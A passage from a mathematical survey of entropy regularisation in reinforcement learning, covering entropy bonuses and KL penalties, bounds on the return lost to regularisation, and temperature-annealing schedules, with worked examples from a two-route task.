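A constant added at each step is harmless only if the agent cannot influence how much of it accumulates. If every state has the same number of actions, this condition holds when all episodes have the same length or when the task never ends. For example, a dummy state can be added after "finish" in which the agent chooses forever between two actions that have no effect. The entropy bonus continues there at 0.69 per step, so finishing no longer cuts it off, and the probability of finishing rises to 0.54, the same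 as with the KL penalty. Gleave and Toyer similarly recommend treating episodes that end early as continuing forever in an absorbing state with its own reward.

The number of actions matters for the same reason. In the two-route task both routes take two steps, but the constant is ln 1 = 0 in N and ln 4 in W. A KL penalty towards the uniform policy therefore removes the entire advantage W gets from having four actions, and at τ = 1 the narrow route has a probability of 0.62, compared with 0.29 under the entropy bonus.

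Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) show in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that changing from any reference policy π₀ to any other π₁ leaves the soft-optimal policy the same if the designer also adds τ ln[π₀(a|s)/π₁(a|s)] to the reward. A KL penalty towards π_ref is therefore the same as an entropy bonus plus an ordinary reward of τ ln π_ref(a|s), which is never positive and is very negative for actions that the reference policy rarely takes. With a uniform reference, this reward is the constant −τ ln|A|.

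The constant can make a noticeable difference in practice. Schulman and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on Atari games with an entropy bonus, with a KL penalty towards the uniform policy, and with neither, changing one line of code between versions. The entropy bonus seemed to do a bit better than plain Q-learning, and the KL penalty did worse, though there were only two runs per game. They suspect that the benefit came from the small positive constant, which encourages longer episodes, and not from the randomness. In some tasks, a constant reward is nearly enough by itself. Gleave and Toyer cite an observation by Kostrikov and colleagues that a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop in a seemingly competent way when its only reward is a fixed positive amount for every step until it falls.

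In other tasks the same constant hinders learning. Yu and colleagues built a chain of five nodes in which the agent starts at the left end and loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode stops. It acts by choosing a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers of at least 0.8 move it to the right. Choosing uniformly at random has an entropy of ln 2, so at τ = 0.2 it adds a bonus of about 0.14 per step, more than the 0.05 the agent loses. SAC made hardly any progress at this temperature. When the algorithm could lower its own temperature, it eventually learned the task, but more slowly than two modified versions. One kept the entropy term only in the current state's policy update, and the other subtracted the running average of the bonus.

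Yu and colleagues then made the right-hand node an ordinary state where the agent could stay, so the task no longer ended. All three versions learned this task about equally well, as the theory predicts.

A two-legged walking robot, which earns up to 300 for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls, also learned to prolong its episodes. After about a million training steps with SAC, it did the splits and sat on the ground until the time limit of 1,600 steps, collecting entropy bonuses. The bonus faded soon afterwards as the temperature fell, but the behavior had not fully disappeared at two million steps. The two modified versions got past this stage quickly. Across a wider set of robot and driving tasks, Yu and colleagues found that using entropy only in the current state's update worked at least as well as the full bonus, although the learning curves were very close on four standard locomotion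 tasks.

With continuous actions, the constant can also be negative. If the policy has to be so precise that its entropy is below zero, the agent receives a negative bonus at every step and may end an episode early when it should keep going. The bonus also depends on the units of the action. Measuring an action on a scale from −10 to 10 instead of −1 to 1 adds ln 10 to the entropy, so the agent gains about 2.3τ more per step even though the task is the same.

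### Shaping under an entropy bonus

Potential-based shaping also leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged, so no choice of potential can correct these effects by moving the agent back towards the original optimum.

This is because the shaping rewards still add up to −Φ(s₀) over a run, under the same conditions on terminal states as before, and do not affect any policy's entropy. Return plus entropy bonus therefore falls by Φ(s₀) for every policy, so the optimal policy stays the same. Gleave and Toyer prove the same result from the soft Bellman equation. In the ordinary proof, Φ(s') could move inside the maximum because it was the same for every action. It can also move inside a log-sum-exp, because lowering every value by the same amount lowers the log-sum-exp by that amount. Q_τ(s,a) and V_τ(s) therefore both fall by Φ(s), and the policy does not change because it depends only on their difference.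 Adamczyk and colleagues extend the result to KL penalties with any reference policy.

In the two-route task, let Φ(W) = 1 and τ = 1. Shaping lowers the soft value of W from 1.89 to 0.89, but the agent gains 1 on entering W, so the wide route is still worth 1.89 from S and the agent still takes the narrow route only 29% of the time.

Shaping can still help the agent learn the soft-optimal policy faster. The ideal potential is now V_τ instead of V*, and Adamczyk and colleagues suggest taking it from a related task that the agent has already solved. If that potential equals V_τ for the new task, the expected shaped reward of an action is Q_τ(s,a) − V_τ(s) = τ ln π_τ(a|s), so the agent can calculate the action's probability directly from its expected immediate reward. For the narrow route at τ = 1, that reward is −1.23, which gives a probability of exp(−1.23) = 0.29.

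Among reward changes that are not potential-based, far fewer preserve the soft-optimal policy than preserve the optimal policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, as Skalse and colleagues showed. The plain bonus of 0.4 for entering W did not change the ordinary optimal policy, but at τ = 0.1 it reduces the soft-optimal probability of the narrow route from 0.974 to 0.40. The probability falls because the soft-optimal policy depends on how much better the best action is, as well as on which action is best.

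Because of this sensitivity, a reward outside the potential-based family could in principle counteract the entropy bonus. Adamczyk and colleagues use a result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that any policy which gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward. A designer could therefore choose a reward whose soft-optimal policy is as close as desired to the true optimum, but would need to know the true optimum first.

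### Reward scale as temperature

Multiplying all rewards by 10 does not change the optimal policies of an ordinary task, but with an entropy bonus it makes the task reward ten times as important relative to randomness. Rewards appear in the softmax formula only as reward divided by τ, so multiplying them by c has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature by c. Schulman and colleagues remark that one could do without the temperature by rescaling the rewards. Accordingly, the theorem about ordinary optimal policies in Gleave and Toyer's primer allows a positive scale factor, but the theorem about soft-optimal policies does not.

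At the temperature where the two routes are equally likely, about 0.36, doubling every reward raises the probability of the narrow route from 0.5 to 0.8, and halving every reward lowers it to 0.33. With rewards ten times as large, the narrow route has probability 0.974 at τ = 1, the same as at τ = 0.1 with the original rewards.

A temperature is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, and a value that works in one task may be far too high or too low in another. If a designer switches the rewards from dollars to cents without adjusting τ, the effective temperature falls by a factor of 100. Training software that divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread also changes the effective temperature, even if τ is fixed, because the divisor changes as the agent improves and its rewards vary more or less.

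## Bounds on the return lost to entropy regularisation

An entropy bonus changes the optimal policy, so a designer needs to know how much true return the agent loses at a given temperature by following the soft-optimal policy instead of an optimal one. This loss is the regularisation error. It is easily confused with the value gap, which does not measure harm to the task. The value gap is the difference between the soft value V_τ(s), which includes the entropy bonuses, and the optimal value V*(s) of the original task.

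A small value gap doesn't guarantee an equally small regularisation error. In the two-route task at τ = 1, the soft value of S is 2.23, the optimal value is 1, and the soft-optimal policy has a true return of 0.65, so the value gap is 1.23 and the regularisation error is 0.35. At τ = 0.1, the three numbers are 1.003, 1 and 0.987, so the value gap is only 0.003 but the error is 0.013.

A KL penalty can only lower a policy's value, so the soft value is at most the true return of the soft-optimal policy, which is at most V*. The return lost to regularisation therefore cannot exceed the gap between V* and the soft value. With an entropy bonus and a finite set of actions, the soft value is at least V*, so it is too optimistic as a forecast of task performance.

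### A bound for any limited addition to the reward

Geist and colleagues bound both errors using a single fact about the added term, which is that it stays between a lower limit L and an upper limit U at every step. The argument has three steps:

1. Follow any policy π. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the added terms in a run total between L/(1 − γ) and U/(1 − γ). The policy's value under the changed reward therefore differs from its true value by an amount between these limits.
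2. The same limits hold for the best achievable values. An agent could always follow the original optimal policy, which is worth at least V* + L/(1 − γ) under the changed reward. No policy can be worth more than V* + U/(1 − γ).
3. Let π′ be the best policy under the changed reward. Its changed value is at least V* + L/(1 − γ), by step 2, and at most its true value plus U/(1 − γ), by step 1. Combining the two gives

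V*(s) − Vπ′(s) ≤ (U − L)/(1 − γ).

The first two steps are their Proposition 3, and the third is their Theorem 2. Their own proof applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, and each application adds another discounted copy of the limit.

Entropy lies between 0 and ln|A|, so an entropy bonus lowers the return by at most τ ln|A|/(1 − γ). The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same reason for calling the soft-optimal policy approximately optimal. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.14. The same bound holds for a KL penalty towards the uniform policy, because the penalty lies between −τ ln|A| and 0, a range of the same width.

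The same bound holds for the one-step version of the bonus, which leaves later entropy out of the advantages. In each state, its policy loses at most τ ln|A| relative to the action with the highest Q-value, and these losses add up to at most τ ln|A|/(1 − γ).

The same three steps apply to any bounded term added to the reward. For the agent that stayed in a room forever because the designer had left the discount out of the shaping reward, the leftover term was 0.01Φ(s'). The potentials were between 0 and 10, so this term lay between 0 and 0.1. At γ = 0.99 the bound on the lost return is 0.1/0.01 = 10, and the agent actually lost 4.95. For the visit-count bonus with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the bound is 5, which is too loose to be useful in a task whose goal gives a reward of 1.

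The bound can also be far too pessimistic because it ignores cancellation. A potential-based term with potentials between −1 and 1 can range from −(1 + γ) to 1 + γ. At γ = 0.99, the bound allows a loss of 398, but the true loss is zero.

A policy can also lose little return while choosing actions very differently from an optimal policy. Suppose an agent chooses once between actions worth 1 and 0.999. At τ = 0.01, it takes the better one only 52% of the time, while an optimal policy always takes it. The loss is still less than 0.0005, because the two rewards differ by only 0.001. The bound does guarantee that if one policy's true return exceeds another's by more than (U − L)/(1 − γ), the first also ranks higher under the changed reward.

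### A three-line proof that uses the reference policy

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, give a shorter proof for KL penalties. Let R(π) be a policy's true return and D(π) the discounted total of its KL divergences from the reference policy over a run. The soft-optimal policy π_τ maximises R(π) − τD(π), so for any optimal policy π*:

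R(π*) − τD(π*) ≤ R(π_τ) − τD(π_τ)

R(π_τ) − τD(π_τ) ≤ R(π_τ), because D is never negative

R(π*) − R(π_τ) ≤ τD(π*), by rearranging.

This bound is also linear in τ, but it depends on how far an optimal policy diverges from the reference. If there are several optimal policies, the designer can use the one closest to the reference. With a uniform reference and k equally good actions in a state, an optimal policy can choose evenly among those k, and its divergence there is ln(|A|/k) instead of ln|A|. If every action is optimal, the divergence and the loss are both zero.

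A KL penalty towards a competent policy can lose much less return than one towards random behaviour at the same temperature. With two actions, for example, the optimal policy's divergence from a reference that takes the best action 90% of the time is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 per step, compared with 0.69 for a uniform reference.

For an entropy bonus, the same three-line argument shows that the loss is at most τ times the extra entropy that the soft-optimal policy collects compared with an optimal one. In the two-route task, the total entropy of a run is the entropy of the distribution over five complete paths, which is at most ln 5 = 1.61. The optimal policy collects none, so the loss is at most τ ln 5. This bound is finite even without discounting, when 1/(1 − γ) would be infinite, because the episode has only two steps.

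### Why the loss falls much faster at low temperatures

The exact loss in the two-route task is 0.5 times the probability of going wide, or

2 exp(−0.5/τ) / (1 + 4 exp(−0.5/τ)).

The denominator is close to 1 at low temperatures, so the loss is then almost exactly 2 exp(−0.5/τ).

| Temperature | True return lost | Linear bound, τ ln 5 | 2 exp(−0.5/τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.354 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
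| 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.124 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.16 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.00009 | 0.08 | 0.00009 |

Lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05 halves the linear bound but divides the actual loss by about 145.

Müller and Cayci prove that this happens in every discounted task with finitely many states and actions, provided the agent can reach every state. For temperatures up to 1, the loss is at most

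K τ⁻ᶜ exp(−Δ/τ),

where K does not depend on the temperature and c is the D(π*) of the three-line proof, for the optimal policy closest to the reference. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponential, multiplied by a positive power of τ. The two bounds can be far apart, but as the temperature falls the exponential outweighs any power of τ, so no analysis could find a better exponent than Δ.

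Here Δ is the action gap, the smallest amount by which a suboptimal action is worse than the best action in its state. In the two-route task it is 0.5. The definition in the paper looks different because Müller and Cayci multiply all returns by 1 − γ, so that a reward of 1 on every step has a return of 1. At γ = 0.99, an action whose unscaled return is 0.5 below that of the best action then has an advantage of −0.005. Their formula for Δ divides the size of this advantage by 1 − γ, which gives 0.5 again.

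To see where the exponential comes from, let t = 1/τ and follow the soft-optimal policy as t rises. Müller and Cayci show that the logarithm of each action's probability changes at a rate equal to the action's advantage under the current policy, counting task rewards only:

d ln π(a|s)/dt = Aπ(s,a).

In the two-route task, for example, when the agent takes the narrow route with probability p, that route has an advantage of 0.5(1 − p), so p rises quickly at first and then levels off near 1.

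The linear bound puts the current policy's values within c/t of the optimal ones, so a suboptimal action has an advantage of at most −Δ + c/t. Integrating this from 1 to t shows that the logarithm of the action's probability falls by at least Δ(t − 1) − c ln t. Exponentiating gives the factor exp(−Δ/τ) and the power of τ. The lost return is the sum, over the states the agent visits, of each suboptimal action's probability times the return lost by taking it, so it shrinks at the same rate.

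The policy also converges at this rate. The KL divergence between the soft-optimal policy and the optimal policy closest to the reference is at most of order τ⁻ᶜ exp(−Δ/τ). So at a low enough temperature the agent behaves almost optimally in every state that the optimal policy visits, which does not follow from a bound on returns alone.

### When the fast decline begins

The exponential only helps once the temperature is well below the gap. Weed (2018), in *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming*, works out the threshold for problems that minimise a linear cost under linear constraints. The simplest case is a single choice among d options, one of which is better than all the others by Δ. The loss is then guaranteed to be at most

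Δ exp(−Δ/τ + 1 + ln d), once τ ≤ Δ/(1 + ln d).

At higher temperatures, the loss may barely fall. With 1,000 options, it is still at least 90% of Δ at τ = Δ/4.6. The guarantee starts at τ = Δ/7.9, and by τ = Δ/10 the loss has fallen to 4% of Δ. If the gap is ten times smaller, the designer needs a temperature ten times lower to reach the same loss as a fraction of Δ.

A small gap delays the fast decline, but it also reduces the loss from each mistake. With two actions, the expected loss from a single choice is Δ/(1 + exp(Δ/τ)). When the gap is far below the temperature, the agent chooses almost at random but loses little, and when it is far above, the agent rarely chooses the worse action. The loss is greatest when the gap is about 1.28τ, where it equals about 0.28τ. The linear bound for two actions is 0.69τ, about 2.5 times this maximum.

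Both results can therefore be right. The loss on a fixed task eventually falls exponentially as the temperature drops, but at any given temperature τ, some task has a gap that makes its loss proportional to τ. A designer who does not know the gap can rely only on the linear bound, and as Müller and Cayci note, finding the gap means solving the original task.

A single nearly optimal action can also make the gap tiny. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0.999 and 0.5. The gap is 0.001, so the exponential bound seems useless until the temperature is far below 0.001. Weed avoids this problem by treating every option within some tolerance of the best as if it were optimal. With a tolerance of 0.001, the gap to the remaining action is 0.499, and the bound is the exponential term for that gap plus 0.001. At τ = 0.05 the bound is 0.0012, while the actual loss is 0.0005. In practice, the gap that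 matters is between the actions a designer would accept and the rest.

### Many actions

Many bad actions can together outweigh one good action, even if each bad action is unlikely and the linear bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. Suppose the gap between the good action and each bad one is five times the temperature. With two actions, the agent takes the good one 99.3% of the time, but with 100,000 actions, only one of them good, this falls to 0.15%.

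Language models choose among this many actions each time they pick the next token, a word or piece of a word. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) argues that pulling every token's probability towards 1/|A| gives weak gains and a large bias, because so few tokens are good. It proposes computing the entropy over a smaller, input-dependent set of tokens. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found the problem in a trained model. Meaningful tokens had nearly all the probability for the first word of an answer before training, but after training with a plain entropy bonus, the distribution was almost uniform and many meaningless tokens ranked near the top.

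Another remedy is to replace the usual entropy with a different measure of randomness. *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (Lee, Choi and Oh, 2017) uses ½(1 − Σπ(a)²), which never exceeds ½. The theorem by Geist and colleagues therefore limits the loss to τ/(2(1 − γ)) for any number of actions.

With this measure, the agent can also give bad actions a probability of exactly zero. In a single choice, it always takes the best action if the gap is at least τ. In the two-route task, choosing evenly among the four actions in W earns a bonus of only 0.375τ. The agent always takes the narrow route if 0.5 − 0.375τ is at least τ, which holds for temperatures up to 0.36. At τ = 0.36, the usual entropy bonus would have made it take the wide route half the time.

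Some other regularisers lose more return than entropy does. Müller and Cayci analyse a family that includes the sum of the logarithms of the action probabilities. This sum falls to minus infinity as any probability approaches zero, so the agent must keep some probability on every action. In a choice between two actions, it takes the worse one with a probability of roughly τ/Δ and loses Δ each time. The average loss is therefore about τ, and it does not fall exponentially as τ decreases.

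### Discount factors close to 1

At γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, and at γ = 0.999 it is 1,000. If the agent can earn a substantial reward at every step, its return grows by the same factor, so the loss may still be small in proportion. If the only reward is a single one at the end, the bound can be much larger relative to the return.

Such a loss can occur. Suppose γ = 0.99, τ = 0.01, and an agent can either finish for a reward of 1 or take any of four idle actions, which give no reward and leave it where it is. Choosing evenly among the idle actions forever is worth 0.01 × ln 4 × 100 = 1.39 in entropy bonuses, more than the reward for finishing. The soft-optimal agent finishes with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷ per step, so it loses almost the whole reward. The linear bound on the loss, with five actions, is 1.61.

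At τ = 0.005 the same agent finishes with probability 0.46 at each step and loses only about 0.012. The change is so abrupt because waiting one step reduces the value only from 1 to 0.99, an action gap of 0.01. When γ is close to 1, a delay reduces the return very little, so tasks in which the agent can put off finishing tend to have small gaps. A temperature that is small relative to the final reward may therefore still be large relative to the gap.

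The exponential bound can be far too loose over long horizons. Suppose an agent chooses forever between rewards of 0.5 and 0, again with γ = 0.99. At τ = 0.05 it picks the worse reward so rarely that its total loss is 0.002. The linear bound at that temperature is 3.5, while the exponential bound is astronomically large because c, the exponent in τ⁻ᶜ, is ln 2/(1 − γ) = 69. The exponential bound becomes tighter than the linear one only at a temperature of about 0.001. The theorem correctly describes what happens as the temperature approaches zero, but a designer could not use it to choose a practical temperature for this task.

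### Continuous actions

With continuous actions, these bounds may give no limit, because entropy can be arbitrarily far below zero, which makes the range U − L infinite. The three-line proof may also give no limit. An optimal policy usually picks one exact action, and any reference with a smooth density gives each exact action a probability of zero. *Entropy annealing for policy mirror descent in continuous time and space* (Sethi, Šiška and Zhang, 2024) points out that the KL divergence of such a policy from the reference is therefore generally infinite.

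The loss itself is finite, however. Sethi and colleagues study continuous-time control problems with a KL penalty and prove that the loss still vanishes as the temperature τ falls to zero. They assume that the set of actions is compact (for numbers, bounded and including its end points), that the costs and the motion of the system change continuously with the action, and that the reference gives every region of actions some probability. For N discrete actions and a uniform reference, their error bound is proportional to τ ln N. For general action sets, they assume an error of order τ times a power of ln(1/τ) and derive convergence rates from that.

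The logarithm comes from a trade-off that one can see by changing the three-line proof slightly. The proof works with any comparison policy π in place of the optimal one, as long as the bound includes that policy's own shortfall:

R* − R(π_τ) ≤ [R* − R(π)] + τD(π),

where R* is the best possible true return. Suppose an agent chooses one number a between −1 and 1 and receives a reward of −a², so the best choice is 0. Compare it with a policy that chooses uniformly from a narrow range of width w around 0. This policy loses w²/12 on average, and its divergence from a uniform reference is ln(2/w). A narrower range reduces its loss but increases its divergence. The best width is √(6τ), which makes the bound τ/2 + τ ln(2/√(6τ)), or 0.026 at τ = 0.01.

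The actual loss is smaller. The soft-optimal policy is very nearly a normal distribution centred at 0 with variance τ/2, so it loses τ/2, or 0.005, in return. The value gap is 0.024, almost five times as large, because it also includes the penalty for concentrating on a narrow range. In this example, the logarithm affects the value gap but not the loss.

Even so, the loss falls only in proportion to the temperature. There is no action gap to make it fall faster, because actions very close to 0 are almost as good as 0 itself. The loss also grows with the number of things the agent controls. A robot that sets ten joints independently, each with a reward of this kind, loses 5τ per step. At γ = 0.99 that adds up to a discounted total of 500τ, which is 5 even at τ = 0.01.

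## Lowering the temperature to recover the original optimum

A designer who wants randomness early in training but a good policy at the end can anneal the entropy term by lowering its temperature during training. The return lost to regularisation vanishes as the temperature approaches zero, so an agent that stayed at the soft-optimal policy as the temperature fell would end with an optimal policy. Real learners lag behind the soft-optimal policy, and how much that matters depends on how fast the temperature falls and how good the learner's information is.

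### The limit at temperature zero

Müller and Cayci prove that in a finite discounted task with a KL penalty, the soft-optimal policies converge to a single policy as the temperature falls to zero, even if the task has many optimal policies. The limit is the optimal policy with the smallest total KL divergence from the reference policy over a run. So if several actions are equally good, the agent still chooses among them at random in the limit.

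The limiting policy need not choose evenly between optimal routes. Suppose one of the four actions in W gave a reward of 1 instead of 0.5, so that both routes in the two-route task could earn 1. With a KL penalty towards the uniform policy, the limiting policy takes the narrow route 80% of the time. To earn 1 in W, the agent must pick the same action out of four every time, which has a divergence of ln 4 from the uniform policy, while in N there is nothing to choose. The wide route therefore carries an extra penalty of τ ln 4. This penalty shrinks with the temperature, but the softmax formula divides it by the temperature, so the narrow route stays about four times as likely as the wide one however low τ gets.

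Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, remove this preference by using two temperatures. The agent computes its Q-values at a temperature σ but applies the softmax at a higher temperature τ, and σ falls faster, so that σ/τ goes to zero. In the example, this makes the narrow route exp(σ ln 4/τ) times as likely as the wide one. The agent takes the narrow route 52% of the time at τ = 0.05 and σ = 0.0025, and 50% in the limit. With a uniform reference, the agent always ends up choosing equally among the optimal actions in each state.

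Outside finite tasks, the limit can miss the optimum. Jhaveri and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of 1 for exactly 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A uniform reference gives 0.5 probability zero, so the soft value is 0 at every temperature, although the best possible return is 1. This cannot happen when there are finitely many actions and the reference gives each a nonzero probability, or when the value changes continuously with the action. Even when the soft values converge to the correct limit, it is not known in general whether the soft-optimal policies converge too.

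### Choosing one temperature for a fixed amount of training

All of this concerns problems that the agent has solved exactly. A learner that has taken k steps has a policy π_k that is not yet soft-optimal, and its true error splits into two parts:

R* − R(π_k) = [R* − R(π_τ)] + [R(π_τ) − R(π_k)].

The first bracket is the regularisation error, which grows with the temperature. The second is the optimisation error, which is how much less true return the learner's policy earns than the soft-optimal policy. A higher temperature makes the bound on this error shrink faster.

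The reason can be seen in the natural policy gradient, the method that most of these theorems cover. Without regularisation, each step multiplies the probability of an action by exp(ηQ(s,a)), where η is the step size and Q is the Q-value under the current policy, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. With a KL penalty towards the uniform policy, each step first multiplies all the log-probabilities by 1 − ητ. This pulls the policy back towards uniform and shrinks the influence of the starting point by the same factor, which compounds to (1 − ητ)ᵏ, or roughly exp(−τηk), after k steps. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* describes the same benefit as extra curvature in the objective.

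The best temperature for a budget of k steps depends on the bound used for the regularisation error. With the linear bound, the total error is of order τ + exp(−τηk). Setting τ = ln k/(ηk) reduces the exponential to 1/k, so the total error is of order ln k/(ηk).

With the exponential bound, the two parts are roughly exp(−Δ/τ) and exp(−τηk/2), where Δ is the action gap. (The ½ appears because Müller and Cayci bound the difference in return by the square root of a difference between log-probabilities.) A higher temperature improves one exponent and worsens the other, so the best choice makes them equal:

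Δ/τ = τηk/2, which gives τ = √(2Δ/(ηk)) and an error near exp(−√(Δηk/2)).

Suppose Δ = 0.5, η = 1 and k = 400. The linear bound gives a temperature of 0.015 and an error of about 0.02, leaving out constants. The exponential bound gives a higher temperature, 0.05, because the regularisation error is already negligible there, and its error estimate is exp(−10), or about 0.00005. Finding the best temperature requires knowing the gap Δ, but any temperature proportional to 1/√(ηk) still makes the error fall exponentially in √(ηk), with a worse exponent.

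Müller and Cayci compare this with training that uses no entropy term. They prove that the error of the unregularised method falls roughly as exp(−Δηk), which is exp(−200) in the example, and that this exponent is the best possible. With exact gradients, these bounds therefore guarantee much slower convergence at the best fixed temperature than at a temperature of zero.

### Schedules that keep falling

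A fixed temperature has to be chosen for a particular length of training, and the regularisation error remains if training continues beyond it. A falling temperature avoids this, and Sethi and colleagues worked out how fast it can fall. Their agent controls a randomly moving system until it leaves a given region, and its policy changes continuously over training time s. They state their results as excess cost, which equals lost return when cost is defined as negative reward. The table gives their bounds after training time S, without constants. For general action sets, the bounds assume a value gap of order τ ln(1/τ), which Sethi and colleagues prove in some common cases.

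| Actions | Temperature | Bound on lost return |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | 1/S throughout | 1/S |
| Finite | 1/(s+1), falling | 1/S |
| General | ln(S+1)/S throughout | (ln S)²/S |
| General | 1/√(s+1), falling | ln S/√S |
| General | ln(s+1)/(s+1), falling | 1/ln S |

In the last two rows, the faster schedule has the worse bound because of the pull towards the reference. At temperature τ the learner forgets its past at rate τ, so its policy reflects roughly the last 1/τ units of training time. It can keep up with the soft-optimal policy only if the temperature hardly changes over that period. The relative change is about |dτ/ds|/τ². For 1/√(s+1) this is about 1/(2√s), which goes to zero reasonably fast. For ln(s+1)/(s+1) it is about 1/ln s, which goes to zero very slowly, and for 1/(s+1) it is always 1, so the learner never catches up.

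With finitely many actions, the learner's policy can lag behind the soft-optimal policy without adding much error. The bound is then essentially a weighted average of all past temperatures, with more weight on later ones. For the schedule 1/(s+1), the weight on time s is s + 1 and the average is 2/(S+2), about twice the current temperature. With general action sets, the soft-optimal policy concentrates on an ever narrower range of actions as the temperature falls. Its divergence from the reference policy can grow without limit, and the bound has to include a term for that divergence.

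These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the faster schedule does worse. Sethi and colleagues say it is unclear whether some other schedule would improve on 1/√(s+1). They also calculated the bound for temperatures of the form 1/(s+1)ᵝ with β between 0 and 1. The best β depended on the length of training and had not stabilized by the longest time they could compute.

*Randomized Optimal Switching Problem and Related Mirror Descent Flow* (Dong, 2026) extends the analysis to problems such as running a power plant, where an operator decides when to switch between a few modes and pays for each switch. In the original problem the operator switches at a definite moment, whereas in the regularised problem switches happen at random and the operator chooses only their rate. Switching promptly then requires a rate of up to order 1/τ, and the penalty for such a high rate makes the value gap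 of order τ ln(1/τ). The temperature schedule 1/√(s+1) again gives a bound of ln S/√S.

In finite tasks with discrete steps, the temperature can fall much faster if the step size grows too. Müller and Cayci cite homotopic policy mirror descent, by Li, Lan and Zhao, which lowers the temperature exponentially while raising the step size. Larger steps reduce the influence of earlier policies more quickly, which offsets the effect of the lower temperature. The error after k steps then shrinks in proportion to γᵏ, and the policies converge to the optimal policy with the most entropy. At γ = 0.99, reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes about 460 steps. Unregularised methods with suitable step sizes can also achieve this rate, and no method of this type can guarantee a better one.

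### Unregularised training follows the same path

Annealing is closely related to training without an entropy term. Müller and Cayci's exponential bound relies on the equation d ln π(a|s)/dt = Aπ(s,a), with t = 1/τ. In the limit of very small steps, the same equation describes the natural policy gradient without regularisation, with t as the training time. At time t, an agent that started from the reference policy and trained on the task reward alone therefore has exactly the soft-optimal policy for a KL penalty with temperature 1/t. This is known as the central path property.

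In the two-route task, an agent that starts from the uniform policy and trains without regularisation for time t takes the narrow route with probability 1/(1 + exp(−t/2)). At t = 10 this probability is 0.993, the same as with a KL penalty at τ = 0.1. Stopping unregularised training early has the same effect as leaving the temperature above zero. Unregularised training also passes through the soft-optimal policies for an entropy bonus if it starts from the policy that makes all five complete paths equally likely, which takes the narrow route 20% of the time.

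Unregularised training with exact gradients therefore passes through every temperature on its way to zero. When several policies are optimal, it ends at the same one as lowering the temperature does, because both converge to the optimal policy closest to the starting policy. *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods* (Li and Wei, 2026) proves that a broad class of unregularised methods, including the natural policy gradient, still converges to a single optimal policy with steps of a fixed finite size.

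Under these conditions, annealing mostly helps with the proof. With finitely many actions, the argument of Sethi and colleagues also gives a bound of order 1/S at zero temperature, so the schedule 1/(s+1) has no better guarantee than training without entropy. With continuous actions, the constant in the unregularised bound is the divergence of an optimal policy from the starting policy, which is generally infinite. Adding the entropy term lets the proof use a smoother target policy at each stage. Unregularised training may still succeed on such tasks.

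### Three schedules in the two-route task

The two-route task is simple enough to compare schedules exactly. Let x be the logarithm of the odds of going narrow, ln(p/(1 − p)), and let the agent start from the uniform policy, with a KL penalty towards that policy. The narrow route is worth 0.5 more, so x follows

dx/ds = 0.5 − τx.

The task reward increases x at a constant rate, and the penalty pulls it back towards zero. At a fixed temperature, x settles at its soft-optimal value, 0.5/τ. The lost return is 0.5/(1 + exp(x)).

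The fast schedule in the table is 1/(s+1) and the slow one is 1/√(s+1). The stopped schedule follows the fast one until s = 4, when the temperature reaches 0.2, and then stays at 0.2.

| Schedule | Lost return at s = 20 | At s = 100 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.00002 | 10⁻²² | 0 |
| Fast | 0.0026 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0 |
| Slow | 0.057 | 0.0042 | 0 |
| Stopped | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

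With the fast schedule, x is about s/4, half of what it would be without a penalty. It is also half the soft-optimal value for the current temperature (25 instead of 50 when s = 100), which is the permanent lag described above. With the slow schedule, x starts 0.5 below the soft-optimal value, and the gap shrinks towards 0.25. The slow schedule does much worse even though x stays close to the soft-optimal value, because that value is itself worse. When the gradients are exact, cooling faster is better here.

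Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus makes the early phase worse. On the fast schedule, the agent at first learns to prefer the wide route because of the bonuses it can collect in W. It returns to even odds only at about s = 3.5. At s = 20 it loses 0.0098, nearly four times as much as with the KL penalty.

In this task, the designer can remove the stopped schedule's permanent loss by having the trained agent always take its most likely action. With an entropy bonus, this works whenever the bonuses still available after the current decision total less than the action gap. Those bonuses can raise the value of a worse action by less than the gap, so the best action still has the highest Q_τ. In the two-route task the condition is τ ln 4 < 0.5, so the temperature has to fall below 0.36 but does not have to reach zero. At τ = 1 the most likely action is the wide route, and removing the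 randomness would lower the true return from 0.65 to 0.5.

### When cooling outruns learning

The theorems leave out exploration, the main reason for using an entropy bonus. An exact gradient contains the Q-value of every action, including those the agent almost never takes, so the agent has nothing to discover. Müller and Cayci also assume that any policy which gives every action some probability will visit every state. Sethi and colleagues assume that random noise moves the system in all directions and that the reference covers the whole action set. Dong notes that the convergence results for switching are deterministic, and that it is still an open problem how errors from limited samples would build up during training.

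Sampling changes the comparison between schedules. Suppose the narrow route pays 2 or 0 with equal probability, so that it is still worth 1 on average, and the wide route always pays 0.5. The agent keeps the average return of each route and chooses by applying the softmax formula to the two averages. With probability 1/8, its first three trips along the narrow route all pay 0, and it then believes that the route is worth nothing. Only another narrow trip can correct this, and it takes one with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.5/τ)). If the agent is in this position at episode 10, its prospects depend on the temperature in each later episode n:

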